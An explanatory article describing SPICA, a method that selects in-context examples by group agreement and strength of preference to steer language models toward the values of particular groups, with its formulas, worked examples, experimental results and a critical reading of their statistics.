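# SPICA: choosing in-context examples by group norms for pluralistic alignment

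## The problem SPICA addresses

SPICA (Scenarios for Pluralistic In-Context Alignment) is a method for steering a large language model toward the values of a particular group of people by choosing which examples to put in the model's prompt. Quan Ze Chen, K. J. Kevin Feng, Chan Young Park and Amy X. Zhang of the University of Washington developed it. They posted a first version of their paper, *Spica* (2024), in November 2024, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published *SPICA* (2025) in the Findings volume of its July 2025 meeting in Vienna.

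Earlier methods for choosing in-context examples pick the stored examples closest in meaning to the user's query. Chen and colleagues mainly argue that the example most similar to a query may not be the one that shows what a group cares about. SPICA therefore also considers how much group members agreed when rating possible answers to each stored example, and how strongly they felt.

### Examples in place of training

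After its initial training, a language model has only learned to continue text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because web pages often list questions together. Developers usually correct this by training the model further, first on sample answers and then on people's choices between answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. In-context alignment uses this method to guide the model's general behaviour, with examples that pair queries with the sort of answer the model should give.

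Han (2023) introduced the term in *In-Context Alignment*. Han took the untuned 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and a library of 9,716 user prompts, each with an answer from GPT-3.5. For each new query, a search program found the library prompts closest in meaning, and Han placed an average of 9.4 of them, with their answers, above the query. GPT-4 then compared the model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Llama 2 won 11.4% of these comparisons without examples and 78.4% with them, which put it level with a model of the same size fine-tuned on about 9,000 examples. Randomly chosen examples still gave a win rate of 62.9%, so most of the gain came from having examples at all, and choosing similar ones added about 15 points.

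One of Han's tests is an early example of the problem SPICA addresses. When asked for a brutal "roast" full of swearing, the model sometimes declined politely and sometimes insulted the user. The five nearest library prompts included requests for a dirty joke and for help cursing someone, both of which ChatGPT had refused, and three harmless requests that had received ordinary answers. All five examples resembled the query but differed on whether to comply, and Han conjectured that this mixture caused the inconsistency.

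Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced URIAL, a method that uses no retrieval, only a general instruction and three fixed examples in the style of a careful assistant. Their comparison of models before and after fine-tuning suggested that this could be enough. Of the tokens (words or parts of words) that the tuned model produced, 77.7% were also the ones the untuned model ranked as most likely, and most of the large differences were in stylistic words such as greetings and disclaimers. However, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later found that most untuned models with URIAL's prompt fell short of their fine-tuned counterparts on a standard benchmark, and did much worse on the second turn of a conversation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, also found weaknesses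 in longer dialogues and in following instructions, though they confirmed that the examples matter more than any other part of the prompt.

SPICA uses in-context examples to change which kind of answer a model gives, depending on the group. GPT-4o, one of the two models in its experiments, was already trained as an assistant, so it does not need the examples to learn how to answer questions. Han pointed out that in-context alignment lets one copy of a model follow different alignments within the same batch of queries, whereas fine-tuning needs a separate set of weights for each.

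### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ, instead of fitting them to one averaged set of values. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that RLHF implicitly optimizes for the average preference and so treats human variation as noise. They also point to evidence that the perspectives of many language models skew male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. They define three ways a model could be pluralistic. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets.

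Under Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. If asked about car-free streets, the model would present the views of people who want to expand them broadly, people who want exemptions, and people who want to keep current access.

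Under steerable pluralism, the model receives an attribute along with the query, and its answer must be consistent with that attribute or follow from it. The attribute may be a value, a school of thought or a group of people. For example, if the attribute is prioritizing access for people with limited mobility, the model should answer the question about streets with that priority in mind and give a coherent explanation.

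Under distributional pluralism, the model should be as likely to give each answer as a member of some reference population would be. If half of the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers over many runs should split in the same proportions.

SPICA is a form of steerable pluralism in which the attribute used to steer the model is a group. Its experiments use four groups of Americans, defined by political party and religious participation. In literature available up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani counted nine works that steer models toward social or demographic subgroups and tie the result to data about real people.

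However, members of a group may disagree, so telling a model to answer as the group would does not always determine what it should say. Sorensen and colleagues observe that a particular ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a moral dilemma, while members of a population may disagree about it. They also warn that broad attributes invite stereotyping. SPICA responds by giving weight to examples on which group members agree. This should give the model a clearer signal, but less information about the questions that divide the group.

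Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, may also be a technical obstacle. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current instruction tuning makes models harder to steer toward people's subjective judgments. An assistant such as GPT-4o may therefore be harder to steer with examples than the untuned models in the early work on in-context alignment.

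### Values and norms

For Chen and colleagues, a group's values appear in its preferences about particular answers. Its norms concern how much weight those values carry relative to one another, and when. This sense of "norm" is narrower than the usual sociological one, a shared standard of acceptable behaviour. Two groups may both value accuracy and respect, but when the two conflict, one puts accuracy first and the other puts respect first. The groups would seem identical if compared only on whether they like accurate answers and respectful answers.

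Suppose a user asks whether a grandmother's herbal tea will cure her diabetes. A search by similarity will return earlier questions about herbal remedies. If the accurate answers to those questions were also kind, both groups will have rated them highly, and the examples won't show whether each group puts accuracy or kindness first. An earlier question about an uncle's faith healer is less similar to the query, but it is the more useful example if one group clearly preferred a blunt answer to it and the other a gentle one.

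The evidence that groups rank shared values differently comes largely from Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities called subreddits. Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, surveyed 2,769 users about 2,151 subreddits in mid-2021. (Zhang also co-wrote SPICA.) For each community they belonged to, respondents ranked nine values by importance: quality of content, variety of content, diversity of people, trust, engagement, inclusion, size, democracy and safety. Safety, meaning the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour, varied most, ranking first in 171 communities and last in 176.

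Priorities also differed with a community's subject. The researchers sorted the 122 largest subreddits by topic. On an eight-point scale, news communities rated the importance of trust 2.62 points higher than meme communities did. Communities built around an identity, such as teenagers or people from India, rated inclusion 1.21 points higher than communities for sharing pictures and video did.

Weld and colleagues also found disagreement within communities, with 13.3% more disagreement about the importance of safety than about the importance of other values. A community's average ranking can therefore hide disagreement among its members.

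This evidence supports the general idea behind SPICA better than its particular application. Respondents ranked qualities of a discussion forum, not of a chatbot's answers, and they had chosen to join their communities, whereas people don't choose most demographic categories. SPICA's participants also rate the appropriateness of answers instead of ranking values, so the method has to infer what matters to the group from the pattern of ratings.

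### How ratings can describe a norm

Chen and colleagues used the return potential model for that inference. The social psychologist Jay Jackson set out this model in 1960. It describes a norm by how members of a group rate a range of possible behaviours. For example, each member might rate one person talking for zero, five, fifteen, thirty or sixty minutes in an hour-long meeting, on a scale from strong disapproval through indifference to strong approval. Plotting the average rating against the number of minutes gives a curve whose height at any point shows the approval or disapproval that a speaker can expect in return.

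Jackson's model describes such a norm by several properties, and SPICA uses three of them. The range of tolerable behaviour covers the talking times for which the curve shows approval, perhaps three to twenty minutes. Intensity is how far the curve lies from indifference, in either direction, across all behaviours. It is high when the group cares a great deal about talking time, whatever length it prefers. Crystallization is how closely members' ratings agree.

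These properties can vary independently. If half of the members strongly approve of a fifteen-minute speech and the other half strongly disapprove, the average rating is indifferent, as it would be in a group where nobody minded. Only the individual ratings distinguish the divided group from the apathetic one, so SPICA stores each person's ratings. Chen and colleagues adapt crystallization into a measure called stability, and combine intensity and tolerable range into a measure called contrast.

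The borrowing is loose in one respect, because the behaviours in SPICA, unlike minutes of talk, do not form a scale. They are five general ways of answering a query: refusing, giving high-level facts, giving specific facts, presenting multiple perspectives or offering an opinion. People find some of these more acceptable than others, but they have no natural order, so there is no range of tolerable behaviour to measure.

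### Precedents alongside rules

SPICA's five ways of answering build on earlier work in the same laboratory. A common approach to alignment gives a model a "constitution", a list of general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed adding judgments on particular cases, much as courts rely on precedent as well as statute. They tried out parts of the process on legal advice, starting from 33 questions people might ask an AI system. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which features of a question affect what kind of answer suits it, such as where a company operates or whether minors use its product. GPT-4 then wrote versions of the questions that varied these features. In the proposal's last step, members of the public would rate from 1 to 5 how appropriate each of five types of response is to each case. The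 types range from a content warning to a specific answer with facts, and SPICA's five are recognizably based on them.

Feng and colleagues also remarked that a case may be a weak precedent if people have no firm opinion on the answer. SPICA's contrast measure quantifies much the same idea.

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether precedents improve decisions. Their procedure retrieves past cases similar to a new one, and a person or a language model marks each as a precedent or as not applicable. The outcomes of the precedents then determine the decision. They compared this with decisions that people or models made from written guidelines on two kinds of task, keeping or removing comments in three subreddits and rating the toxicity of social media posts as two demographic groups would. Precedents raised accuracy in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage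 points when people judged and by 20.8 to 32.9 points when language models did. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where users judge one another's personal conflicts, neither difference was statistically significant. The human part of the study was small, with 95 participants.

Another result in that paper is less encouraging for SPICA. Chen and Zhang also asked their human participants to make their own decisions after looking through the retrieved cases, without being bound by the precedents they had marked. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions from guidelines. The pattern reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where free decisions gained 20.0 points. The researchers could not run the same comparison with language models because the full set of cases would not fit in the prompt.

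The examples SPICA places above a query do not bind the model. Precedents can mechanically determine whether to keep or remove a comment, but they cannot determine a written answer to an open question in the same way. SPICA also has no step for checking whether a retrieved case applies, so much depends on retrieving the right ones.

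## How SPICA selects and presents examples

SPICA takes its examples from a bank of scenarios, each consisting of a user prompt, several possible responses, and individual people's ratings of those responses. For each new query, SPICA scores every scenario for the group in question and puts the best-scoring ones in the model's prompt. Each scenario appears with the response that the group rated highest and, in some versions, the one it rated lowest.

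### Building the scenario bank

The prompts came from PRISM (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024), a collection of 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 English-speaking participants from around the world, who also scored the models' replies. The PRISM researchers asked for some conversations about the participant's values, some about a controversial subject, and some with no guidance.

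Chen and colleagues dropped the unguided conversations because most were simple requests for information that gave groups little to disagree about. They randomly drew 360 of the remaining prompts for the scenario bank, 150 for tuning the method and 75 for the final test. They caution that this selection favours controversial topics and probably captures some values better than others. They also report, in the first version of the paper, that many of the scenarios illustrated similar values, so some of the raters' work was redundant.

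Chen and colleagues generated new responses in each of SPICA's five classes instead of reusing PRISM's. PRISM's responses came from models that developers had already aligned to one collective set of values, so a group with different norms might not find a good answer among them. Ratings of separate replies are also hard to interpret, since a low rating may mean that the reply was poor or that the question had no good answer.

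| Response class | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Politely decline, explain why, and suggest somewhere else to ask |
| High-level facts | Briefly give objective facts, with no suggestions |
| Specific facts | Give detailed objective facts with sources and links, and no suggestions |
| Multiple perspectives | Describe the different values people may hold and the answer that each would favour |
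| Opinion | Confidently recommend the best option, even if some people would consider it controversial or harmful |

GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, each wrote three responses per class for every prompt, because a model's output varies from run to run. Some responses did not fit their class. For example, safety training might prevent a model from giving an opinion, or a question might not have several perspectives to present. The researchers therefore asked people to rate both the text of a response and the general strategy behind it.

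### The groups and their ratings

The four groups combined political party (Democrat or Republican) with regular participation in religious activities (yes or no). Chen and colleagues chose these characteristics partly because similar ones had predicted Americans' opinions about AI in an earlier survey, and partly because they could recruit people with these characteristics on Prolific, a website for paid study participants. They did not try to make the participants representative of each group, and they warn against using the results to draw conclusions about groups such as religious Republicans. They also do not recommend politics and religion as the basis for dividing users in practice.

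A total of 544 people rated the responses for the scenario bank and the tuning set. Each saw 15 prompts, with one response from each class, and rated how appropriate each response was from 1 ("inappropriate") to 5 ("appropriate"), with 3 meaning "undecided". They then rated each response's strategy on the same scale, regardless of how well the response carried it out. The median participant took 30 minutes. At the study's rate of 12 dollars an hour, pay for the ratings came to roughly 3,300 dollars.

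This gave each scenario two raters per group, which is very few for measuring agreement. If two religious Democrats happen to give similar ratings, the scenario looks like a settled norm of their group. The two may also have rated different texts, since each class had three versions and each person saw only one.

Chen and colleagues point out in the first version of the paper that keeping individual ratings makes it easier to redefine the groups later. Someone can sort the same raters into new groups and collect more ratings only where a group has too few.

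### Stability and contrast

SPICA computes two measures from a group's ratings of the responses to a scenario. In the formulas below, r(p, y) is person p's rating of response y, N is the number of raters, and K is the number of responses. Both sums run over all raters and all responses.

stability = −(1 / NK) · Σ (r(p, y) − average rating of response y)²

contrast = (1 / NK) · Σ (r(p, y) − average rating given by person p)²

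Stability compares each rating with the ratings other group members gave the same response. It is zero when they all agree and becomes more negative the more they disagree. Contrast compares each rating with the ratings the same person gave the other responses. It is zero for someone who rates all five responses the same and high for someone who finds some much more appropriate than others.

Stability adapts crystallization from Jackson's return potential model. *ValueScope* (Park et al., 2024), a study of norms on Reddit, measured crystallization as the inverse of the variance, so more agreement gives a larger number. SPICA instead uses the negative of the variance, which stays finite when the variance is zero, as it often will be with only two raters.

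Contrast adapts intensity and the range of tolerable behaviour, but it can differ sharply from intensity. If every member of a group rates all five responses 1, intensity is high because everyone strongly disapproves, but contrast is zero. A zero score makes sense here because the scenario could not show a model which kind of answer the group prefers.

The contrast formula above uses each rater's average across responses, which corrects an apparent error in the paper's notation. Chen and colleagues use the same symbol for the average in both formulas, and in the stability formula it means the average rating of one response across raters. If contrast used that average too, it would always equal stability with the sign reversed and add no information. They also describe contrast as the variance between responses for each rater, which has to be calculated from the rater's own average.

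### Scoring the scenarios

SPICA combines the two measures with similarity:

score = c + w₁ · similarity + w₂ · stability + w₃ · contrast

The scenario with the lowest score is the best. An OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-3-large, turns the query and the scenario's prompt into lists of numbers that represent their meanings. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is at most 1. The three weights and the constant c differ between groups.

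As an invented example, take the earlier question of whether a grandmother's herbal tea will cure her diabetes, and suppose the bank contains three scenarios, each with two raters from the user's group. Their ratings appear in the order of the five classes: refusal, high-level facts, specific facts, multiple perspectives, and opinion. The score is 2 − 0.3 · similarity − 0.2 · stability − 0.1 · contrast, where the weights are only illustrative.

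| Question in the bank | First rater | Second rater | Similarity | Stability | Contrast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should I talk my uncle out of seeing a faith healer? | 1, 3, 4, 5, 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 1.62 |
| Can turmeric replace my arthritis pills? | 5, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 5 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 1.6 | 1.92 |
| Which herbal teas have no caffeine? | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.79 |

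The raters of the faith healer question agree completely, so its stability is 0. Each rater's five ratings average 3 and differ from that average by −2, 0, 1, 2 and −1. The contrast is the average of the squares of these differences, which is 2.

For the turmeric question, the raters have equally strong but opposite views on refusals and opinions. In each of those two classes, both ratings lie 2 points from the class average, so the variance is 4. The other three classes have a variance of 0. The average variance over the five classes is 1.6, so stability is −1.6. Contrast is 1.6 because each rater clearly prefers some responses to others.

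Similarity-only retrieval would choose the turmeric question. SPICA chooses the faith healer question, which is the least similar of the three but the only one on which the group has a clear, shared preference.

Stability and contrast do not depend on the query, so a scenario that scores well on them has the same advantage for every query, and only similarity can offset it. With the weights in this example, the turmeric question would rank above the faith healer question only if its similarity to the query exceeded the faith healer question's by more than 1.2. This is practically impossible, since similarity cannot exceed 1 and is rarely far below 0 for ordinary text. If the weights on stability and contrast are large, SPICA will therefore tend to retrieve the same few scenarios for many different queries.

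### How SPICA learns the weights

Chen and colleagues set the weights by measuring how well the ratings of one scenario match those of another. They compare two people's ratings with the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the ratings across response classes. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the division by the number of classes. Used as printed, it would make every error about 2.2 times as large, but it would not change which scenario has the smallest error.

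The 150 tuning prompts also have ratings from each group, so SPICA can treat a tuning prompt as a new query, compare each person who rated it with each person who rated a scenario in the bank, and average the errors over all pairs. A low average means that people in the group found the same kinds of answer appropriate in both cases, so the scenario should be a good example for that query.

Linear regression then finds the weights and constant that best predict this mismatch from similarity, stability and contrast. A real query has no ratings, so SPICA uses the predicted mismatch as the score. The formulas describe how to choose a single best scenario, though Chen and colleagues note that the same approach could select several.

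One weakness of this procedure is that it fits the regression to predict the mismatch for good and bad examples alike. Retrieval depends only on ranking the best candidates correctly, and weights that predict well on average may not rank those candidates well.

Chen and colleagues plotted the learned weights without giving exact values. Most were negative, as one would expect, since more similarity, agreement or strength of feeling should mean a lower error. Weights learned from ratings of strategies were close to those learned from ratings of responses. When they pooled the preferences of all four groups, stability mattered more than contrast, but they did not find this pattern within individual groups.

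Similarity generally received a smaller weight than the other two measures. Chen and colleagues found this unsurprising because similarity has a different range of values. But its range is narrower, usually between 0 and 1, whereas stability can fall to −4 and contrast can rise to almost 4. If the regression used these values without rescaling, similarity would need a larger weight to have the same influence, so its smaller weight suggests that it had little effect on which examples were chosen. SPICA may therefore risk retrieving the same scenarios repeatedly.

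For the two non-religious groups, similarity sometimes received a positive weight, which means that SPICA favored scenarios less similar to the query. Chen and colleagues suggest that non-religious people may see religious topics as less alike than religious people do. Similarity may also have had very little predictive value in the regression for these groups, in which case a small weight could be positive or negative by chance.

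### What the mismatch measure rewards

A scenario can have a low mismatch because the group's average preferences for it are close to those for the query, or because the people who rated it agree with one another. These two effects can be separated algebraically.

Consider a single response class. Let P be the rating given by a randomly chosen rater of the example, and Q the rating given by a randomly chosen rater of the query. If the two choices are independent, the expected squared difference is

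E(P − Q)² = variance of P + variance of Q + (mean of P − mean of Q)²

Averaged over the five classes, the first term equals the negative of the example's stability. The second term depends only on the query, so it is the same for every candidate. Only the third term measures whether the group prefers the same answers for the example and the query. Choosing more stable examples therefore lowers the expected squared error even if the average preferences match no better.

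For example, the turmeric and caffeine questions both have an average rating of 3 in every class. Suppose two people rate the classes for the new query about the grandmother's diabetes, and both give 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2. For each example, the difference between its average ratings and the query's then contributes 2 to the expected squared error. The caffeine question has no other error, but disagreement between the turmeric question's raters adds 1.6, for a total of 3.6.

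This result comes from analyzing the formulas, not from the experiments, and it is exact only for squared errors. Chen and colleagues average the square roots, which do not separate into terms this way, but the effect remains. In this example, the average root error is 1.41 for the caffeine question and 1.89 for the turmeric question.

Some penalty for disagreement is reasonable because agreement gives the model a clearer signal. However, a lower mismatch alone does not show that SPICA has found examples closer to the group's average preferences.

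The measure rewards contrast only when the group's strong preferences about an example favour the same kinds of answer as its preferences about the query. If both raters of an example had given 5, 3, 2, 1, 4, nearly the reverse of the query's ratings, the squared error would be 8, four times that of the caffeine question. An example on which nobody has strong preferences is thus a fairly safe choice by this measure, although it teaches the model nothing. Whether contrast helps depends on how far a group's strong preferences carry over between questions, which the regression must estimate from the ratings.

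### Four ways to present an example

Every prompt begins with the same general instruction to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. SPICA then adds the retrieved examples in one of four formats. Participants later compared the aligned answers with a control response, which was generated using the general instruction without any examples.

A positive format (P) shows only the response with the highest average rating in the group, while a contrasting format (C) also shows the one with the lowest. Either format can show each response's text (R) or the instruction for its response class (I). Chen and colleagues call the four combinations P-I, C-I, P-R and C-R.

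In the C-R format, the faith healer question might appear like this:

> Example
>
> Query: Should I talk my uncle out of seeing a faith healer?
>
> Appropriate answer: That depends on what matters most to you. If it's his health, you might urge him to see a doctor as well. If it's his beliefs, you might start by asking what he gets from the visits.
>
> Inappropriate answer: I'm sorry, but I can't advise you on family matters. A counsellor may be able to help.

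The labels come from the rating scale. The answer presenting multiple perspectives averaged 5, so it is labeled "appropriate", and the refusal averaged 1, so it is labeled "inappropriate". In the C-I format, the instruction to describe different values and the instruction to refuse would replace the two answers. A P-R prompt would leave out the refusal.

The other two questions would make poor examples in any format. All of their average ratings are 3, so every answer would be labeled "undecided". That label accurately reflects the ratings for the caffeine question, but for the turmeric question it hides two strong and opposite opinions.

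The prompt does not name or describe the group. A model steered toward religious Republicans receives only questions and the answers or instructions that religious Republicans rated best or worst. This avoids directly invoking a stereotype of the group, but the model must infer the group's preferences from a few examples.

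## What the authors' experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested SPICA in three stages. They first measured how well its retrieved examples matched a group's preferences, then asked people to compare the four prompt formats, and finally compared SPICA with similarity-only retrieval on new queries. Each stage used two models from 2024, the May version of GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The researchers considered the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 but did not have enough memory to run it reliably.

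### Retrieval error

For each of the 150 tuning prompts, SPICA and similarity-only retrieval each chose a scenario from the bank. Chen and colleagues then calculated the error between the ratings of each chosen scenario and the group's ratings of the tuning prompt. Averaged over the four groups, the error was 1.602 for similarity-only retrieval and 1.419 for SPICA with GPT-4o's responses, and 1.597 and 1.435 with Llama's.

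For comparison, two people who chose every rating at random would have an average error of about 1.9, so even SPICA's examples only roughly indicated what a group member would think of the answers to a new query. Some of this error is unavoidable because members of a group disagree about the query itself.

| Group | GPT-4o, similarity-only | GPT-4o, SPICA | Llama, similarity-only | Llama, SPICA |
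|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | 1.524 | 1.263 | 1.476 | 1.299 |
| Non-religious Democrats | 1.644 | 1.475 | 1.707 | 1.694 |
| Religious Republicans | 1.710 | 1.500 | 1.556 | 1.119 |
| Non-religious Republicans | 1.531 | 1.439 | 1.650 | 1.627 |
| All four groups pooled | 1.600 | 1.524 | 1.594 | 1.404 |

The error fell more for the religious groups, and with Llama it hardly changed for the other two. Chen and colleagues suggest that the religious groups had more preferences that applied across many topics. If so, a few scenarios with strong agreement, the kind SPICA favours, could match many queries well.

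The researchers had already used these 150 prompts to fit SPICA's weights, and they acknowledge that the improvement "should not be surprising". The regression fits only three weights and a constant for each group, too few to memorize 150 prompts, so the improvement would probably be only somewhat smaller on new queries. Part of the improvement may also come from agreement among the examples' raters, which lowers the error by itself.

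### Prompt formats

The second experiment recruited 240 people. Each rated the answers that five hypothetical AI systems gave to tuning prompts. Four of the systems used SPICA's retrieved examples, each in a different format, and the fifth, the control, used no examples. The outcome was the rating delta, which is a participant's rating of a response made with examples minus their rating of the control response. The table gives the average deltas for GPT-4o.

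| Group | Best instruction (P-I) | Best and worst instructions (C-I) | Best response (P-R) | Best and worst responses (C-R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | 0.03 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Non-religious Democrats | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Religious Republicans | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Non-religious Republicans | 0.19 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| All participants | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.10 |

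Contrasting responses did best overall, but nearly all of their gain came from Republicans. Chen and colleagues report this result as significant (p = 0.030, analysis of variance). Analysis of variance is normally used to test whether any of several averages differ, and they do not say which averages they compared, so the p-value may not show that contrasting responses beat the control.

With Llama, no format averaged more than 0.01 above the control, and the differences between formats were not significant. The researchers suspect that a model this small is worse at generalizing from examples. For the final test, they used the two formats that had done best on GPT-4o, positive instructions and contrasting responses.

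### The final test

In the final test, 120 new participants rated answers to the 75 queries that the researchers had held back. About a third rated answers aligned to the pooled preferences of all four groups, and the rest rated answers aligned to their own group. The abstract of the first version includes only the latter 80 people, while the published abstract includes all 120. The results are the same in both versions.

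No method was significantly better than the others overall on either model. On GPT-4o, similarity-only retrieval and SPICA with positive instructions both scored 0.019 above the control response on average, and SPICA with contrasting responses scored 0.072 above it. A gain of 0.072 is equivalent to raising one answer in fourteen by one point on the five-point scale. On Llama, similarity-only retrieval scored 0.051 below the control, SPICA with positive instructions scored 0.111 below it, and SPICA with contrasting responses scored 0.005 above it.

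The results for GPT-4o differed by party:

| Group | Similarity-only | SPICA, positive instructions | SPICA, contrasting responses | Contrasting responses minus similarity-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | 0.113 | 0.200 | 0.100 | −0.01 |
| Non-religious Democrats | 0.127 | −0.067 | 0.047 | −0.08 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.074 | −0.059 | 0.089 | 0.16 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.111 | −0.007 | 0.052 | 0.16 |

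Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that all groups benefit from alignment. This is true relative to the control response, which every group rated below SPICA's contrasting-response answers. But relative to similarity-only retrieval, ratings were about 0.16 points higher in both Republican groups, 0.01 lower among religious Democrats, and 0.08 lower among non-religious Democrats.

Whether the claim holds also depends on the model and the format. With positive instructions, only religious Democrats rated GPT-4o's answers above the control. With contrasting responses, Llama's answers scored 0.113 below the control among religious Democrats and 0.037 below it among non-religious Republicans.

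Ratings were more even across groups with SPICA. On GPT-4o, the gap between the highest and lowest average group ratings was 0.24 with similarity-only retrieval and 0.05 with SPICA using contrasting responses. Most of this change came from higher ratings by Republicans, and some came from lower ratings by non-religious Democrats.

Under similarity-only retrieval, the shortfall for non-religious Republicans was significant in two comparisons with other groups (p = 0.031 and p = 0.049). With contrasting responses, Chen and colleagues found no significant differences between groups, but samples this small could easily miss a real difference. They do not report a more direct test, which would compare how much switching from one method to the other changed each group's ratings.

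The researchers suggest that SPICA mainly helps groups that existing models serve poorly, and cite research by David Rozado that found many language models favour liberal views. This could explain why Republicans had more to gain from alignment. It does not explain why retrieving examples by similarity alone lowered Republicans' ratings, since those examples also showed the answers Republicans had rated highest. The researchers attribute the difference between the two methods' results to SPICA's choice of examples.

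### How much ten raters per group can show

Each person rated answers to 15 queries. The printed averages for each model are exactly what nine or ten people per group would produce, or 38 people in all. For example, nine non-religious Republicans gave 135 ratings of each method's answers. Their average of 0.052 for contrasting responses means their ratings of those responses total 7 points more than their ratings of the control responses, while their ratings for similarity-only retrieval total 15 points less.

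The 0.16-point advantage of contrasting responses over similarity-only retrieval was significant for non-religious Republicans (p = 0.044, paired t-test). For religious Republicans, p was 0.051. But the significant result came from one of four group comparisons on GPT-4o alone. If the methods were equally good, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time.

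The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy for multiple testing, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For four tests the threshold is 0.0125, and neither result meets it. Counting both models and both SPICA formats would give 16 comparisons and an even stricter threshold.

*How to Use and Report on p-values*, a guide for researchers, also recommends confidence intervals, which show how precise an estimate is. The p-value of 0.044 implies a 95% interval from just above 0 to about 0.32 points. The true benefit for non-religious Republicans could be anywhere from negligible to about twice the estimate.

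The evidence for Republicans as a whole is somewhat stronger. The two Republican groups consisted of different people and showed the same gain. Combining their p-values by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent tests, gives about 0.016. However, the choice to combine these groups came after seeing that they had the largest gains, so even this figure overstates the evidence.

These calculations assume that the original tests were valid. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they averaged each person's ratings before testing or treated every rating as a separate observation. One person's 15 ratings are likely to resemble one another, so treating them as independent would usually make the p-values too small.

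The results for the positive-instruction format also indicate how uncertain the group results are. The method stayed the same between the format experiment and the final test, but the queries and raters changed. The format's gain on GPT-4o rose from 0.03 to 0.20 for religious Democrats and fell from 0.19 to −0.01 for non-religious Republicans. Both shifts are slightly larger than the 0.16-point benefit the researchers report for Republicans.

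Contrasting responses gave more consistent results. On GPT-4o, they scored above the no-example control in every group in both experiments, though sometimes by as little as 0.02. This consistency is better evidence of a small gain than any single group's result.

Small human evaluations are common in this field. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 117 comparisons in 41 papers from a 2019 language processing conference, and most of the comparisons used 100 items or fewer. A later survey of evaluation practice, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), concluded that typical rating studies are too small to detect small differences between models, and that comparing high-quality models takes more judgments because they may differ less often or more subtly.

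That applies here because GPT-4o already responded capably in the control condition. If ratings varied as much in the other groups as the p-value implies for non-religious Republicans, a study would need roughly 160 raters per model, compared with 38 in the final test, to have an 80% chance of detecting the overall difference of 0.053 between contrasting responses and similarity-only retrieval.

### Better examples or a better format

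In the final test's similarity-only condition, Chen and colleagues showed the model only the highest-rated response to each retrieved scenario. In the better of the two SPICA conditions, they used different scenarios and also added the lowest-rated response. The difference in ratings could therefore come from the choice of scenarios, the extra response, or both.

The format experiment suggests that the extra response could account for all of SPICA's 0.053-point advantage in the final test. Every format in that experiment used SPICA's retrieval, and on GPT-4o contrasting responses still scored 0.14 points higher than the best response alone. The difference was 0.15 points among religious Republicans and 0.20 among non-religious Republicans, about as much as their 0.16-point gains in the final test.

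SPICA's retrieval may still help. The format experiment used different queries and raters, and the extra response helped Democrats there too, but in the final test they preferred similarity-only retrieval. The researchers did not test similarity-only retrieval with the contrasting format, which would have separated the effect of retrieval from that of format. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell from the ratings whether SPICA's main idea, choosing examples by group norms, improves a model's answers.

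### Pooled preferences

Chen and colleagues also ran SPICA on the combined ratings of all four groups, treating everyone as one group. Separate participants from each group rated the resulting responses. In the format experiment on GPT-4o, responses generated with positive instructions were rated 0.19 higher than the control response, and those generated with contrasting instructions were rated 0.20 higher. The two formats with example responses produced no gain. When SPICA was run separately for each group, the best format had produced an average gain of only 0.10.

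The researchers think that instructions did better because no single example response represented everyone's values well. An instruction such as "explore possible responses for different values" may also be easier for a divided population to accept than any particular answer.

The final test allows a comparison of pooled and group-specific alignment with each method:

| Model and preferences used | Similarity-only | SPICA, positive instructions | SPICA, contrasting responses |
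|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, participant's own group | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.072 |
| GPT-4o, pooled | 0.070 | 0.110 | 0.052 |
| Llama, participant's own group | −0.051 | −0.111 | 0.005 |
| Llama, pooled | 0.203 | 0.060 | 0.156 |

In five of the six comparisons, using pooled preferences scored higher than using those of the participant's own group. On GPT-4o, the simplest pooled method, similarity-only retrieval, did about as well as the best group-specific one. If people in these groups want substantially different answers, examples based on their own group's ratings should have scored higher.

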